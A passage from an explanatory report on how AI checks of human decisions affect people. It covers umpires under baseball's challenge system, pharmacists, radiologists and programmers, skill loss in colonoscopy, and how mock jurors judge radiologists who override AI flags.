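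Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, compared umpires' original calls in 2026 with those of the previous 11 seasons. Umpires called a smaller strike zone than the earlier trend predicted, but their calls near its edges were no more consistent than the trend predicted. Among four-seam fastballs near the edge, they called strikes on 25% of those outside the zone, down from an average of 42%. They still called balls on about 15% of those inside it.

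This change is hard to attribute to the challenge system because the strike zone was redefined at the same time. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone and tried to adjust for the older definitions, but they could not fully separate the two causes. The direction of the change also doesn't suggest that umpires were mainly trying to avoid challenges. The fielding side challenged wrong calls more readily than the batting side did, so umpires trying to avoid being overruled should have called more strikes, but they called fewer. Adjustment to the new zone seems more likely to explain most of the change, though Almog and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Michopoulos and colleagues, in which uneven pressure from challenges did shift umpires' calls within games.

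After the system changed a single call from ball to strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although a small one could have been missed. If the same is true in other work, a person who accepts an occasional flag may fix that decision without learning much for the next one.

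Umpires became more even-handed in one respect in 2026. They had tended to call a smaller strike zone for frequent All-Stars than for other batters, which favoured the All-Stars, but that year the difference narrowed.

Many wrong calls went unchallenged here too. When the umpire was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players have to judge the pitch by eye, and a team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning pitch to Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals that the umpire called a third strike, although tracking data placed it outside the zone. The Royals had two runners on base and both challenges left, but Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended.

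### What carries over to medicine and software

AI review in a pharmacy or clinic should put less pressure on first decisions than Hawk-Eye does in tennis. Hawk-Eye is almost always right, and thousands of people see its rulings, which are final. An AI reviewer is often wrong, and a pharmacist who knows that most of its flags are false has little reason to be embarrassed by one, especially since the pharmacist can overrule it and usually nobody else sees the message. However, AI review checks every decision instead of waiting for a challenge, so a mistake is less likely to go unexamined.

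The lesson most likely to carry over is that showing alerts for only one kind of decision could push people toward the other. The German mammography software interrupts only when a radiologist reads a suspicious examination as clear. A radiologist who dislikes these interruptions can avoid them by sending more women to the consensus conference. Pharmacists might likewise reject more doubtful bottles if they saw messages only when they were about to release a drug. Both would be errors on the safe side, but they would take up the time of people who are already busy. The same design could instead make people more willing to clear a case if they trusted the alert to catch dangerous mistakes.

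People may also learn the checker's standards instead of the right ones. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), the strike zone that baseball's system enforces differs from the one in the rulebook, so an umpire who moves towards the system's zone does not necessarily follow the written rules more closely. Similarly, a programmer could learn to write code that draws no comments from an AI reviewer. This would improve the code where the reviewer is right, but it would not address defects the reviewer cannot detect.

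A hospital or software company could test this fairly cheaply by switching AI review on and off in alternate weeks, telling staff which weeks were which, and recording each initial decision before any AI flag appeared. Comparing the two sets of decisions with what later turned out to be true would show whether staff became more careful, less careful or more prone to one kind of error when they knew AI would check their work. The mammography and pharmacy studies did not report such a comparison.

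### Sharing responsibility with a second checker

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to do less when someone else shares responsibility for a task. It differs from complacency about a machine, covered under "Do people follow wrong AI reviews or trust AI's silence?", because it can arise between two people who don't especially trust each other. Each may feel that a missed error would be only partly their fault.

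A second check can still help even if it makes people somewhat less careful. Suppose two people each independently miss 10% of errors. Together they would miss 1%. If each relaxed and missed 20%, together they would miss 4%, which is still better than one careful person. The benefit would disappear only if each missed about 32%. In practice there is less room for carelessness, because people tend to miss the same errors.

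Software does not check less carefully because a person is also checking, so replacing one of the two people with an AI removes half of this problem. The remaining person might still make less effort. An AI also cannot take the blame, so the person could feel more responsible than they would with a human partner. These are guesses, and the tennis study is only partly reassuring, because its officials were corrected in public and it was clear who had made the mistake. When an error gets past a programmer, an AI reviewer and a colleague, it may not seem to be anyone's fault. GitHub's option to count an AI's approval adds to this concern, because a programmer may treat that approval as a sign that someone else has judged the code safe.

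### Do people lose skill?

People who use AI for a long time could become worse at deciding without it. This matters for AI review because the person is meant to make the first decision unaided, and because the AI cannot check every case.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect growths during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that they compared only procedures done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

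This measurement comes from real medical work, but it may not reflect lost skill. The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or another change at the centres may have affected the result. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

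In contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with detection software had better results in their later, independent colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. Only six doctors took part, so individual talent could explain the difference. Still, beginners may learn from being shown growths they would have missed, whereas experts have less to learn and could lose a habit they already have.

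A loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against the benefit of using the AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials consistently show doctors find more adenomas with the software than without it. So the loss would mainly harm patients examined without the software.

AI review should carry less of this kind of risk than software that marks growths as the doctor looks, because people still search and decide on their own every time. These studies did not test this. A service could find out by occasionally measuring how accurate its staff's first decisions are and checking whether that accuracy falls over the years.

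### Overriding an AI that turns out to be right

If a person overrides an AI flag and is wrong, a lawyer can use the record of that decision. Bernstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells AI radiology software, gives the figures on its page *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

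| Share who held the radiologist liable | AI also missed it | AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that jurors were about as likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem as when nobody had used AI. So in these cases the AI could hurt the radiologist's defence but not help it.

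Jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when they were told how often the AI is wrong. The share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong. Many real systems raise far more than one false flag for each true one, so disclosing their error rates might help a radiologist even more.

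The order of work matters too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. In AI review, the person also reads before and after the AI's check, so it may be easier to defend in court than having the AI go first. It isn't clear whether jurors were impressed by the independent first reading or by the extra effort.

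An experiment on chemotherapy doses suggests that physicians face less legal risk when they follow an AI's advice. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that mock jurors judged physicians more favourably when they had accepted the advice, even when it was wrong and harmed the patient.

These results give doctors a reason to accept flags they believe are false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology experiments, argues that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer needless tests and anxiety as a result. If fear of a lawsuit had led the Stockholm radiologists to recall every woman whom only the AI had flagged, they would have recalled 22 times as many women from that group as they did. They might also have found cancers they had missed, so some extra caution might be worthwhile.

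The experiments measured the opinions of people who read a short written scenario, not jury verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. The experiments also didn't observe any radiologists, so the claim that fear of liability changes what radiologists do is an inference. A hospital can still reduce the risk at little cost by saving the radiologist's first reading with a time stamp, recording why they rejected a flag, and tracking how often its AI's flags are wrong.
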